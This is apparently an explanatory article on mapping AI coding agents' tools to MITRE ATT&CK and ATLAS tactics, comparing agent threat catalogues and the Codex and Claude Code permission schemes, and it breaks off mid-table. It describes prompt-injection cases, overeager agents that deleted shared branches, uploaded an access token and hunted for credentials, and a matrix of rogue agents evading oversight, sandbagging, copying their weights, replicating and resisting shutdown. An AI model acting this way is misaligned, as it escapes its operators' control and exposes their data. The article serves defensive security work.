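# Mapping AI agents' tools to known persistence and escalation tactics

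## Agents, tools and the catalogue of attacker tactics

Mapping an AI agent's tools to attacker tactics means identifying, for each function the agent can call, which known intruder tactics it would make possible. These tactics come from public catalogues that security teams have kept for years, which describe how intruders stay inside a system, widen their access and take data out. The catalogues also apply to agents because agents and intruders both run commands, edit files and start programs, and a command has the same effect on a machine whoever issues it.

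Here, an agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop until it finishes a task. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), edits a file or schedules a task. On each pass through the loop, the model reads the record of the work so far and picks a tool call. Ordinary software then carries out the call and adds the result to the record.

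Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly sales report has stopped arriving. The agent reads the project's files, runs the report program, corrects a faulty line and schedules the program to run at 2 a.m. every day. These steps are routine, but the scheduled job will keep running after the session ends, even with the agent switched off, and it will run whatever program it points to.

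An affordance is what a tool makes possible for the agent, including uses its designer did not intend. Agents usually have many more affordances than tools, mostly because of the shell, which can start any program the agent's account may use. An agent with a shell but no scheduling tool can still schedule tasks, since every major operating system includes utilities for it. Anthropic's engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes permission settings in the company's coding agent that reflect similar reasoning. In auto mode, a classifier (a second AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) reviews risky calls in place of a person. When a user switches the mode on, the software drops any standing permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as blanket shell access, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

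### How ATT&CK is built

The best-known catalogue of intruders' behaviour is MITRE ATT&CK. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, began it in 2013. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it was meant to document how advanced hacking groups behaved inside Windows networks, for a project on detecting intruders who had already got in. ATT&CK now has separate parts for company networks and cloud services (Enterprise), phones (Mobile) and industrial control systems (ICS). A coding agent's work falls mostly under Enterprise. MITRE's ATLAS and several newer catalogues cover AI systems specifically and borrow much of ATT&CK's vocabulary.

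The top level of that vocabulary is the tactic, an attacker's goal at one stage of an intrusion, which MITRE calls the "why" of an action. A technique is a general way of reaching that goal, the "how", and a sub-technique is a narrower version of it. Under the tactic Persistence, for example, MITRE lists the technique Account Manipulation, and under that the sub-technique Additional Cloud Roles, in which an intruder adds permissions to a cloud account they control. Most technique pages also list procedures, which are specific uses seen in real intrusions, and mitigations, which prevent the technique or limit its damage. The tactics have no fixed order, and a single intrusion need not involve all of them. This suits the study of agents, where the only thing to classify may be one odd tool call in an otherwise normal session.

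The current version, v20, came out on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations in the Enterprise part. *Updates* (2025) listed 14 tactics and 216 techniques a year earlier. MITRE revises the catalogue about twice a year, so a claim that a set of permissions covers a given share of ATT&CK means little unless it names the version.

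MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", and its main source is public incident reports. MITRE also draws on published research into new techniques that are close to what attackers already do, reasoning that attackers tend to adopt these quickly. Nearly all of the catalogue is a history of people breaking into computers, so an agent's action may have no entry simply because no human intruder ever had a reason to take it.

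*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest published test of how well such a history fits attacks carried out in large part by an AI model. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and maps what the account holders did with the company's models to ATT&CK v18. All 13,873 observed actions could be mapped, and together they covered all 14 of v18's tactics. This is slightly weaker evidence of fit than it seems, because the researchers selected accounts with enough detail to map. The study also covers people misusing a model, rather than agents going wrong while working for their owners.

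One group in the data, which had run an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, received the highest possible risk score, 100. Yet its record of 30 techniques across 13 tactics looked much like those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. The group differed in the software it had built around the model, which let an agent chain the stages of an attack together and decide for itself what to do next. Guru and colleagues found no ATT&CK identifier for this capability. Their finding applies to v18, and MITRE has since added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in v20, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The finding still suggests that the number of techniques within an agent's reach is a poor measure of its danger.

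### Four tactics and a technique they share

Four of the 15 tactics are most relevant to whether an agent could persist after its session ends, expand its own access, change its environment or move something out of it.

Persistence means keeping access or influence after a restart, a new session or an attempt at removal. MITRE lists restarts, changed credentials "and other interruptions". For an agent, the usual interruption is the end of a session, so anything that carries the agent's influence into the next session counts as persistence.

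Privilege Escalation means gaining wider access than was granted. MITRE notes that intruders can often enter and explore a network with an ordinary account but need higher permissions to carry out their plan. Agents differ because someone has deliberately given them an account and permissions. Whether an agent has escalated therefore depends on what its operator meant to grant, which operators do not always write down.

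Defense Impairment is the newest of the four. MITRE created it on 28 April 2026, when v19 of ATT&CK split the broad tactic Defense Evasion in two (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Guru and colleagues had found Defense Evasion in the behaviour of 84.4% of their accounts, more than any other tactic. Stealth now covers hiding and passing for normal activity, while Defense Impairment covers direct interference with defences, including disabling security tools, altering firewalls and loosening file permissions. The split helps with agents because a reviewer can often see from a tool call alone that it would switch off a log, whereas calling an action stealthy requires judging what the agent was trying to look like.

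Exfiltration means moving data out of a system without authorisation. MITRE's *Exfiltration* says the adversary "is trying to steal data", often after compressing or encrypting it. The definition based on authorisation is broader, because it also covers an agent that posts a confidential file in the wrong place without intending to steal it.

Agent developers do not always sort actions the way ATT&CK does. Anthropic groups its default block rules by kind of harm. The group for actions that degrade security includes disabling logs, installing login keys or recurring jobs that give lasting access, and changing the agent's own permission settings. ATT&CK puts the keys and jobs under Persistence and the disabled logs under Defense Impairment. The agent's own permission settings have no obvious counterpart in a catalogue of human intrusions. Defense Impairment is probably the closest match, though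 MITRE's examples there are things like firewalls, antivirus programs and audit logs.

The tactics also overlap, as the scheduled job from the sales-report example shows. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017), a technique page last revised in May 2026, lists several reasons an intruder might schedule a job. The job runs the intruder's code, which is the tactic Execution. It runs again at every startup or at set times, which is Persistence. It can also run under a chosen account, which is Privilege Escalation if that account has higher permissions than the intruder's own. For the sub-technique that uses a scheduling utility called At, MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019) adds running programs on other machines as part of Lateral Movement, the tactic of spreading through a network. More generally, MITRE explains that techniques for Privilege Escalation and Persistence often overlap because the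 operating system features that let an intruder stay can also run with elevated permissions.

Real cases tend to be simple. In the 2025 attacks on Poland with wipers (programs that destroy data), the intruders used the task scheduler on FortiGate network firewalls to run their scripts every week.

Because a technique can serve several tactics, a mitigation may address one and leave another in place. MITRE lists five mitigations for Scheduled Task/Job. One is a setting that makes scheduled tasks run under the account of whoever created them instead of the all-powerful system account. This deals with the escalation, but the job still starts every night with ordinary permissions. Another limits who may create tasks on remote machines, which leaves local jobs unaffected. A permission scheme's coverage of Scheduled Task/Job therefore has to be assessed separately for each tactic.

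### Three sources of the same tool call

If the coding agent has created a second nightly job that nobody asked for, there could be at least three quite different explanations.

An outsider may have hijacked the agent. In that case, the agent opened a web page while looking up the error message and followed instructions planted there to create the job. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for instructions hidden in content an agent reads and written to redirect it. The adversary is the person who planted the instructions, and the model has no aim of its own in creating the job.

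Or it may be a misaligned agent, which acts against its operator's intent without any outside attacker. In the standard case, the agent pursues its own goal, and its job is a means to that goal.

The third story is more ordinary and much easier to find in company records. The agent was trying to fix the report, decided that a nightly check would be a good idea, and set one up. Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it understands what the user wants but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. Its internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches (parallel versions of a code base) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted to change the structure of a live database. In another case, an agent ran into a login error partway through a task and began searching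 configuration files for other credentials, as an intruder would.

There is no sharp line between overeager and misaligned agents, because both do things their operators did not want. They differ in whose goal the action serves. Anthropic also counts honest mistakes as a separate cause. For example, an agent that deletes a shared resource because it thinks it is a private test copy has misjudged the facts, rather than its authority as an overeager agent would.

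The cause of an agent's misbehaviour matters a great deal to the person who has to fix it. A hijacking calls for a search for the planted text, misalignment casts doubt on the model itself, and overeagerness may need only a clearer instruction. The cause matters much less at the moment of the tool call, when Anthropic's answer is to block the action regardless. However, Anthropic tuned its classifier on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, the kinds for which it had real examples.

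### Reading an action without knowing the motive

A catalogue of tactics is useful here, but it can also mislead. MITRE defines every tactic by what "the adversary is trying" to do. An analyst writing up a break-in can safely assume that purpose, because someone did break in. With an agent, there may be no adversary. Filing the unrequested nightly job under Persistence therefore means that the job would help someone who wanted to stay in the system, and leaves open whether anyone did.

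Security teams faced this difficulty with human users long before AI agents. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025), a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, covers techniques whose observable traits are not enough to determine intent. Its example is System Network Configuration Discovery, which means looking up how a machine connects to its network. Intruders do this, but it is also routine work for administrators. Attackers take advantage of the ambiguity by using tools already on the machine, so defenders must "infer motive from security logs".

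To remedy this, Feffer and colleagues propose using three kinds of context. Peripheral context is outside intelligence about who is attacking similar organisations. Chain context is what happened before, after or alongside the action. Technique context covers who performed the action and with what privileges, what commands or files it involved, and when and where in the network it took place. In a follow-up, *Context to Confidence*, Cunningham and Feffer (2026) ranked the logs that could supply such context by qualities such as how precise they are, how promptly they arrive and how hard they are for an attacker to evade.

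Both projects concern human intruders, and some of the clues weaken when the actor is an agent. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop commonly works under the programmer's own account, so the "who" clue may point to the programmer. Activity at odd hours is weak evidence when the software runs all night. Outside intelligence about hacking groups may help with a hijacked agent but not with an overeager one. Chain context weakens least, because the record of a session can contain the request that started the work, which an intruder's trail never contains.

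Anthropic's tests of its classifier support the same conclusion. The version in use receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions of any variant, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's explanations and tool results worsened performance on a test set of overeager actions, though the set had only 52 cases, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It still matters in practice because, according to Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic was making auto mode standard for new sessions on most plans from 14 August.

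In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly recognised the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, a set of proposed code changes, and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the code's history, although the user had not mentioned overwriting anything.

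## Catalogues of tactics written for AI agents

ATT&CK assumes that the adversary is a person, but the catalogues written for AI systems differ on this point. In ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, the adversary is an outsider and the AI system is the target. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers ways that agents go wrong, whether or not anyone is attacking them. In the Loss of Control Threat Matrix, the agent itself is the adversary. A reviewer who finds a nightly job that nobody asked for could therefore read it as a sign of an outside attack, a design problem or a hostile act by the agent, depending on the catalogue.

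### ATLAS and its evidence labels

ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, dates from October 2020 and has much the same structure as ATT&CK. The July 2026 release of its data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 16 tactics. Fourteen are ATT&CK tactics adapted to AI, each with a link to the original. The other two have no ATT&CK counterpart. AI Model Access means getting to use or examine a model, and AI Attack Staging means preparing an attack on one, for example by poisoning it or training a stand-in model.

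Some of ATLAS's adapted definitions are narrower than the ATT&CK originals. Persistence in ATLAS means keeping a foothold "via AI artifacts or software", and MITRE's examples are poisoned training data and manipulated models. Exfiltration means stealing AI artifacts or other information about the AI system. An ordinary scheduled job fits ATT&CK's Scheduled Task/Job much better than either of these definitions. In July, ATLAS still had Defense Evasion as a single tactic, three months after MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic of that name. MITRE describes the aim of the ATLAS tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. An agent that switches off an ordinary audit log fits clearly under Defense Impairment in ATT&CK, but only loosely in ATLAS.

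ATLAS has grown so quickly that any figure for its size needs a date. MITRE counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in version 5.0.0, from autumn 2025. By November, version 5.1.0 had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI that takes its figures from MITRE's change log. The most recent count, on an undated page by EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, is 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, since techniques and sub-techniques totalled 140 in November.

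Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly. MITRE numbers the releases by year and month. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) used release 2026.08 in *SoK*, an October study of prompt injection, and later releases have probably followed.

Since version 5.0.0 of ATLAS, MITRE has given techniques a maturity label, which grades the evidence that attackers could use them. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a realistic trial, such as an exercise in which friendly testers play the attacker. Realized means a real attacker has used it against an AI system. ATLAS has a lower bar for entry than ATT&CK, whose main source is reports of actual intrusions, because a technique can enter ATLAS on laboratory work alone. Readers can identify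 such techniques by their label and can also filter the matrix by maturity.

MITRE grades techniques and sub-techniques separately, and the grades can differ. Search Open Technical Databases, which means reading published research to learn how a target uses AI, is graded Demonstrated. So is its sub-technique for preprint repositories, but the one for technical blogs is only Feasible. The grades also don't measure how much harm a technique does. Acquire Public AI Artifacts is graded Realized, and it includes downloading a published model, which many people do every day for innocent reasons.

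MITRE's case studies also include both attacks and demonstrations. One describes how planted instructions could extract private data from Slack AI, the assistant in the Slack messaging service. It lists PromptArmor, the security firm that published the problem, as the "actor". According to dates given by Damianakis and Psounis, MITRE added this case more than 14 months after the incident. MITRE has since become much faster. It added a case study on OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, three days after the incident, and within the week Sundar (2026) announced a wider analysis in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*.

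### What ATLAS lists for agents

MITRE added the first entries specific to agents in autumn 2025. It developed them with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents and maintains an open-source matrix of attacks on them. Zenity counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques from this work. It has some commercial interest in a long list of threats, which is one more reason to read the maturity labels.

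Several of the 14 concern influence that outlasts a session. In AI Agent Context Poisoning, an adversary persistently changes an agent's behaviour by tampering with the material its model reads before it acts. Its two sub-techniques are Memory, which affects future chat sessions, and Thread, which lasts for the rest of one conversation, though that conversation may span several sessions.

The technique Modify AI Agent Configuration covers an agent's own permission settings, which have no clear entry in ATT&CK. The adversary changes the files that configure agents on a machine. Zenity notes that such a change persists after any single agent ends and affects every agent that shares the configuration. A file-editing tool is therefore more significant than its name suggests if it can reach those files.

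The entries on credentials differ mainly in where the password or key is stored. RAG Credential Harvesting concerns secrets in the document store that a model searches before it answers (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). Organisations often load internal documents into such a store without checking them for passwords. Credentials from AI Agent Configuration concerns secrets in the agent's settings, which often include the keys to other services. Removing secrets from the settings file addresses only this technique. MITRE later added AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting, in which the adversary uses the agent's tools to collect credentials from whatever those tools can read.

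Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation is probably the most useful entry for mapping tools to tactics. The adversary prompts the agent to take a legitimate-looking action with a tool that can write, and the tool's input contains sensitive information. Zenity's examples include sending an email, editing a document, updating a customer record and generating an image. On this definition, any tool with write access is a candidate, including many that people wouldn't normally think of as ways to send data out. Whether a tool is a real exfiltration route depends on who can read what it writes. For example, a comment on a public page exposes the data to outsiders in a way that a note in a private file does not.

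Other entries describe an attacker doing the same exercise as the defender. Under Tool Definitions, the attacker finds out which tools the agent has to learn what actions it can take, what data it can reach, and what ways it has to send data out. Activation Triggers covers the events that start an agent, such as an incoming email or a newly added document. These matter for scheduling because a stranger can start an agent that runs whenever an email arrives.

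Zenity presents the first ATLAS update of 2026, which added more agent techniques, as a response to agents that call tools and operate continuously across systems. In older threat models, a person starts each piece of work. Damianakis and Psounis classify prompt injections by how the planted text is built to mislead the model, and on that view poisoned tools and poisoned memories are new channels for familiar tricks. They may well be right, but ATLAS's division by channel is more practical for designing a permission scheme, which can require review before an agent writes to its memory or loads a new tool but can't control how persuasive a piece of text is.

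There is little evidence of how often attackers try these tactics. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own computers. Over 84 days, from June to September 2026, the decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most were automated attempts to find the servers, identify them and list their models. The rest included prompt injection and some requests aimed at agents' tools. The decoys had no model behind them, so the study records attempts but does not show which would have worked. They also imitated a server that only runs models, which attackers have less reason to target than an agent with someone's files and passwords.

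### The dispute over gaps in ATLAS

In a March 2026 draft, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, claimed that ATLAS lacked lateral movement and other techniques relevant to agents. This would be a serious omission, because an agent with access to several systems could help an intruder spread between them.

The claim about lateral movement was already out of date. According to MITRE's data, it created the tactic on 27 October 2025, five months before the draft. The addition raised the number of tactics from 15 in version 5.0.0 to 16 in version 5.1.0. The error may have come from using the older version, for which the claim was correct. In September 2026, Elzer and colleagues listed Lateral Movement among ATLAS's tactics, along with Command and Control (communicating with compromised systems to direct them), which has been in ATLAS since April 2024.

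The claim about agent techniques is also wrong as a general statement. By March 2026, ATLAS had the 14 entries from autumn 2025 and others added in February with version 5.4.0. A narrower version of the complaint would still be partly justified, because MITRE's description of Lateral Movement assumes an intruder who takes over the agent to reach something else. The adversary moves through an organisation's AI environment towards resources such as model registries, notebooks and training pipelines. MITRE calls agents "a valuable target" because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

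ATLAS includes most of the relevant actions, but it has no category for an agent that takes them on its own initiative. If an agent uses credentials it found to log into a second server, with no intruder involved, a reviewer can file this under Lateral Movement only by ignoring the adversary in the definition, as with ATT&CK. None of ATLAS's 16 tactics specifically covers an agent copying itself to another computer.

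### The OWASP list and its missing adversary

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. Its entries, coded ASI01 to ASI10, are risk categories much broader than ATLAS techniques. OWASP also maintains a longer guide to threats and mitigations for agents, which it updated to match the new list. The guide now covers 17 threats.

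The list draws on incidents and expert judgement, but it does not grade its evidence as ATLAS does. OWASP (2025) ties several entries to named cases. Its example for Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), in which planted content redirects the agent, is EchoLeak, a flaw that let hidden instructions extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its example for Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) is an exploit involving GitHub's connector for agents. Researchers found and demonstrated both, so these incidents are closer to ATLAS's "Demonstrated" grade than to its "Realized" grade. That is reasonable in a list meant to warn developers early, but it means the ranking is not a count of attacks.

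Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) is the entry closest to the subject of affordances. Microsoft summarises it as misuse of legitimate tools through unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs. In unsafe chaining, calls that may be harmless individually form a harmful sequence. Reading a customer file and sending an email are each fine, for example, but together they can leak data, and a permission scheme that judges each call separately could approve both. Ambiguous instructions can lead to misuse without an attacker, as arguably happens when the programmer asks for a report to be "kept working" and gets an unwanted nightly job.

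Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) concerns the access delegated to an agent. An agent often works under its user's account, holds keys to several services and passes tasks to other agents, which may receive some of its permissions. Microsoft describes the entry as exploiting this delegated trust to gain unauthorised access. By contrast, TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* says an agent may "unintentionally reuse, escalate, or leak" the access it has inherited. The second description fits the agent in Anthropic's incident log that hit a login error and searched for other credentials.

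ASI03 also shows why Privilege Escalation can be an awkward label for agents. An agent may start with all of its user's permissions and cause harm by using one of them for a task that didn't require it. A reviewer looking for a change in permissions would find none.

Rogue Agents (ASI10) covers malicious or compromised agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. It is the list's closest entry to a misaligned agent, but it also includes hijacked agents because OWASP focuses here on how an agent behaves after it deviates. This focus is sensible for detection but less helpful for repair, which depends on the cause.

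In announcing the list, OWASP (2025) says that tool misuse and privilege abuse "showcase how attackers can subvert agent capabilities or their supporting infrastructure". The entries are broader and can also cover careless instructions, excessive permissions and faulty agents. This breadth makes the list the easiest of these catalogues to apply to an overeager agent, but also the hardest to use for measuring coverage, because one action can fall under several entries.

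An agent might read a web page with hidden instructions and then email a confidential file to a stranger. In ATLAS, the last step is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. On OWASP's list, the episode is a goal hijack because the hidden instructions redirected the agent, tool misuse because the agent sent the file with its email tool, and perhaps privilege abuse as well, if the agent could open the file only with its user's access. Damianakis and Psounis compared how such lists, including one from the US standards agency NIST, treat prompt injection. They found that the lists share little beyond the distinction between direct injection, in which the attacker addresses the model as its user, and indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in something the model will read. Their comparison covers only prompt injection, but the example suggests that the lists are hard to match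 more generally. A team that has covered eight of OWASP's ten entries cannot work out from that what share of ATLAS techniques it has covered.

### Catalogues in which the agent is the adversary

Two catalogues from 2026 deal directly with misaligned agents. In June, Google DeepMind published TRAIT&R, an ATT&CK-style taxonomy for misaligned AI systems used inside a company. The Loss of Control Threat Matrix has a single author, who has led cybersecurity at a growing company and has no formal training in AI safety.

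The matrix follows the structure of ATT&CK. It describes rogue agents, which pursue goals that conflict with those of their developer or operator and are capable enough to act on them. Such an agent is treated as an intelligent insider, someone who already has legitimate access and turns it against the organisation. The matrix takes the misalignment as given and does not cover how likely it is. The end point is an agent that copies itself and runs on computers nobody is monitoring.

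Its six tactics are in rough order of escalation, though they can overlap or run at the same time. Each technique has one of four capability levels. Full means that agents have completed the technique from start to finish, and Partial means that they have done part of it. Theoretical means that the possibility comes from existing literature, and Proposed means that it comes from the author. The 25 techniques divide as follows.

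| Tactic | The agent's goal | Full | Partial | Theoretical | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Learn about itself, its surroundings and its monitoring | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence Evasion | Get past logs, safety classifiers or human oversight | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource Acquisition | Obtain money, computing power or human help | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exfiltration | Copy its own weights or valuable data outside | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
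| Replication | Run copies of itself on new machines | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Persistence | Keep operating despite attempts to stop or remove it | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The four entries under Defence Evasion are Oversight Evasion, Human Manipulation, Sandbagging, and Control and Containment Evasion. The four entries at the Full level are exploring a system through a shell, finding credentials, gathering an organisation's internal knowledge and transferring its data out. All four involve finding or moving information, and they are close to what ordinary agents do at work. Five of the seven Persistence techniques are only ideas so far, taken from the literature or proposed by the author. ATLAS would have no label for these five, because even its Feasible label requires a working demonstration.

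The author warns that many of the evaluations behind the levels are at least a year old and that current models probably do considerably better, so the levels are best read as a minimum. The author recommends retesting them with every major model release, and describes the matrix as incomplete and open to contributions.

Most of the evidence, however, comes from controlled settings, often with agents that researchers had explicitly told to attempt the technique. Even in the real attack that supports the Full rating for gathering internal knowledge, the AI model was working for human attackers. Such evidence shows that an agent can do something when asked, but not that it would do so against its operator's wishes.

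Each technique in the matrix applies only to agents with the access it requires, and the reader has to check whether a given agent has that access. This makes the matrix easy to combine with a tool list. For example, shell exploration does not apply to an agent without a shell, and the author's first suggestion for that technique is to disable the shell unless the work needs it.

However, its seven persistence techniques concern behaviours such as resisting shutdown and keeping dormant copies in reserve. None covers scheduled tasks, saved memories or configuration files, which are the means of persistence an ordinary coding agent is most likely to have available. For those, a reviewer still needs ATT&CK and ATLAS, even when the suspected adversary is the agent.

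The suggested defences also change along the sequence. For the early tactics, the author recommends measures operators can apply themselves, such as narrow and short-lived credentials, human approval for privileged tools and logs that nobody can alter. By Replication and Persistence, the agent may be running on someone else's computers, where its original operator's permission settings no longer apply. The author expects that only cloud providers could then see it and shut it down, and urges AI developers to make arrangements with them in advance.

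## How agent permission schemes work

A permission scheme determines which of an agent's tool calls run freely, which wait for review and which never run. OpenAI documents one for its coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic documents one for Claude Code. The two schemes have similar parts, but by default Codex mainly limits what a command can reach, while Claude Code mainly checks beforehand whether the command should run.

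### One tool call from request to result

Suppose the agent repairing the sales report finds that the report program needs a software package that isn't installed, and decides to download it. The model's request consists of a tool name (here, the shell) and the tool's input (here, a command). The software that runs the agent can check the request at several points before carrying it out.

The earliest check comes before the model writes anything. If a rule forbids a whole tool, the software can leave that tool off the list it gives the model. Claude Code works this way, according to Anthropic. Denying the shell by name removes it from the list, while denying only certain shell commands keeps the shell available and blocks those commands when the model tries to run them.

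When the model requests a tool call, the software checks it against allow and deny lists. It runs calls that match an allow entry without asking the user and blocks those that match a deny entry. If a call matches neither list, an approval prompt can show the user the proposed command and wait for a yes or no. An automatic reviewer, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, can decide in the user's place.

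The command may then run inside a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network it can reach. The operating system usually enforces these limits, whatever the command is for. In a sandbox with no network access, the download would fail even if an allow rule had permitted the command.

The software adds the result or the refusal to the record, and the loop continues. The agent can therefore try another approach after a refusal. Codex and Claude Code both intervene after several refusals.

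Organisations can fix many of these rules through managed settings, which an administrator installs and users cannot override. These settings apply at the same points as a user's own rules.

### Blocked, reviewed and allowed calls

Sorting tool calls into three outcomes makes permission schemes easier to compare. A blocked call does not run, and nobody gets the chance to approve it. A reviewed call waits for a person or an automatic reviewer to decide on that particular call, and it counts as reviewed even if it is rejected. An allowed call runs without such a decision. If a user approves one download and turns off further prompts, that download is reviewed and later ones are allowed.

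These categories are rough. Careful and careless review count the same, so coverage measures whether a check exists rather than how well it works. An allowed call may also be nearly harmless because the sandbox is restrictive, so an outcome is only meaningful together with the sandbox settings.

Logging is separate from all three because it records what happened to a call but doesn't prevent anything. Codex can export logs of user prompts, approval decisions and tool results, but both the export and the inclusion of prompt text are off by default.

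Logs are still useful after an agent has acted. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an AI triage agent that helps investigate when security software flags odd activity by Codex on an employee's machine. The triage agent reads the Codex logs for the original request, the approvals and any network decisions, then passes its analysis to the security team. The logs provide the chain context that Feffer and colleagues recommend for ambiguous techniques, which can distinguish a benign mistake from something worse. If the agent has already sent a file to a stranger, the log can help explain how it happened but can't undo it.

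### Codex's sandbox and approvals

OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which sets what a command can do, from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask for approval.

In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands inside the workspace (the project folder and temporary folders). The danger-full-access mode removes the sandbox's limits on file and network access.

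Under the on-request policy, the agent asks for approval when it needs to cross the sandbox boundary. Under the never policy, it cannot ask, so any action beyond the boundary fails. A stricter policy, untrusted, requires approval for every command except known-safe read operations. If nobody has added exceptions, the common combinations in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* correspond to the three outcomes as follows.

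| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Edit a project file | Edit a file elsewhere | Use the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read-only | on-request | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| read-only | never | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| workspace-write | on-request | Allowed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| workspace-write | never | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| danger-full-access | never | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

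For a folder under version control, where users can undo changes, Codex recommends workspace-write with on-request. The agent fixing the sales report could then correct the faulty line freely but would have to stop before downloading the package. For other folders, Codex recommends read-only mode.

The `never` policy appears in both the safest and the riskiest rows of the table. Removing prompts makes an agent more restricted if the sandbox is tight and less restricted if there is no sandbox, so it's impossible to judge a configuration from its approval policy alone.

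The sandbox covers every program that a command starts, including package managers and test runners. In workspace-write mode, tools can edit the workspace except for the folders .git, .codex and .agents, which stay read-only along with everything in them. The .git folder holds the project's version history, and .codex holds Codex configuration. This restriction protects against the ATLAS technique Modify AI Agent Configuration by preventing tools from changing those files.

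Commands have no network access by default. If a user turns it on, commands can reach any destination unless the user also limits traffic by domain. Web search is a separate tool with its own setting. By default, it returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live. This reduces exposure to planted instructions, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

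The cloud version of Codex divides each job into two phases. During setup, the machine can use the network and any stored secrets to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline unless the user has enabled internet access. An agent hijacked during the second phase would not have the secrets and, by default, would have no connection to send data out.

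Users can make exceptions by writing rules for commands that begin with particular words. A rule can allow those commands to run outside the sandbox, prompt the user first, or forbid them from running there. OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, because a rule that allows a whole programming language can remove the sandbox boundary.

A newer system, still in beta, replaces the sandbox modes with permission profiles. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a profile as a named policy that sets read, write or no access for each file path and allows or denies each network domain. Profiles do not combine with the older settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads sets an old sandbox mode, Codex normally uses the old settings and ignores the default profile. An administrator can reverse this by publishing a list of permitted profiles, and should remove the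 older settings first.

### Auto-review in Codex

By default, Codex sends its approval requests to the user. With auto-review on, eligible requests go to a second agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The writable folders, network setting and protected paths stay the same, and the same calls still pause for approval, so no outcome in the table above would change.

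The reviewer receives a compact transcript and the exact proposed action. The transcript usually includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. Under its policy, it looks for attempts to send out private data, search for credentials, persistently weaken security or destroy things. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, needs sufficient authorisation from the user for high-risk ones, and denies critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

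After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A user can approve one denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still refuse it.

OpenAI says that auto-review evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary, so a harmful edit that is possible inside the workspace never reaches the reviewer. OpenAI advises people who get too many review requests to adjust the sandbox to fit their normal work instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

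OpenAI's own deployment adds managed requirements. Employees can use read-only or workspace-write mode but not full access. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Auto-review handles requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so engineers can work with few interruptions, but they cannot turn the sandbox off.

### Claude Code's permission modes

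Claude Code also has a sandbox, but users have to enable it. Without it, protection depends mainly on the permission mode, which determines what happens to calls that no rule covers. The table shows the usual result for two kinds of call with the sandbox off, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

| Mode | Edit a project file | Run a shell command that changes something |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reviewed by the user | Reviewed by the user |
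| acceptEdits | Allowed | Reviewed by the user, except common file operations inside the project |
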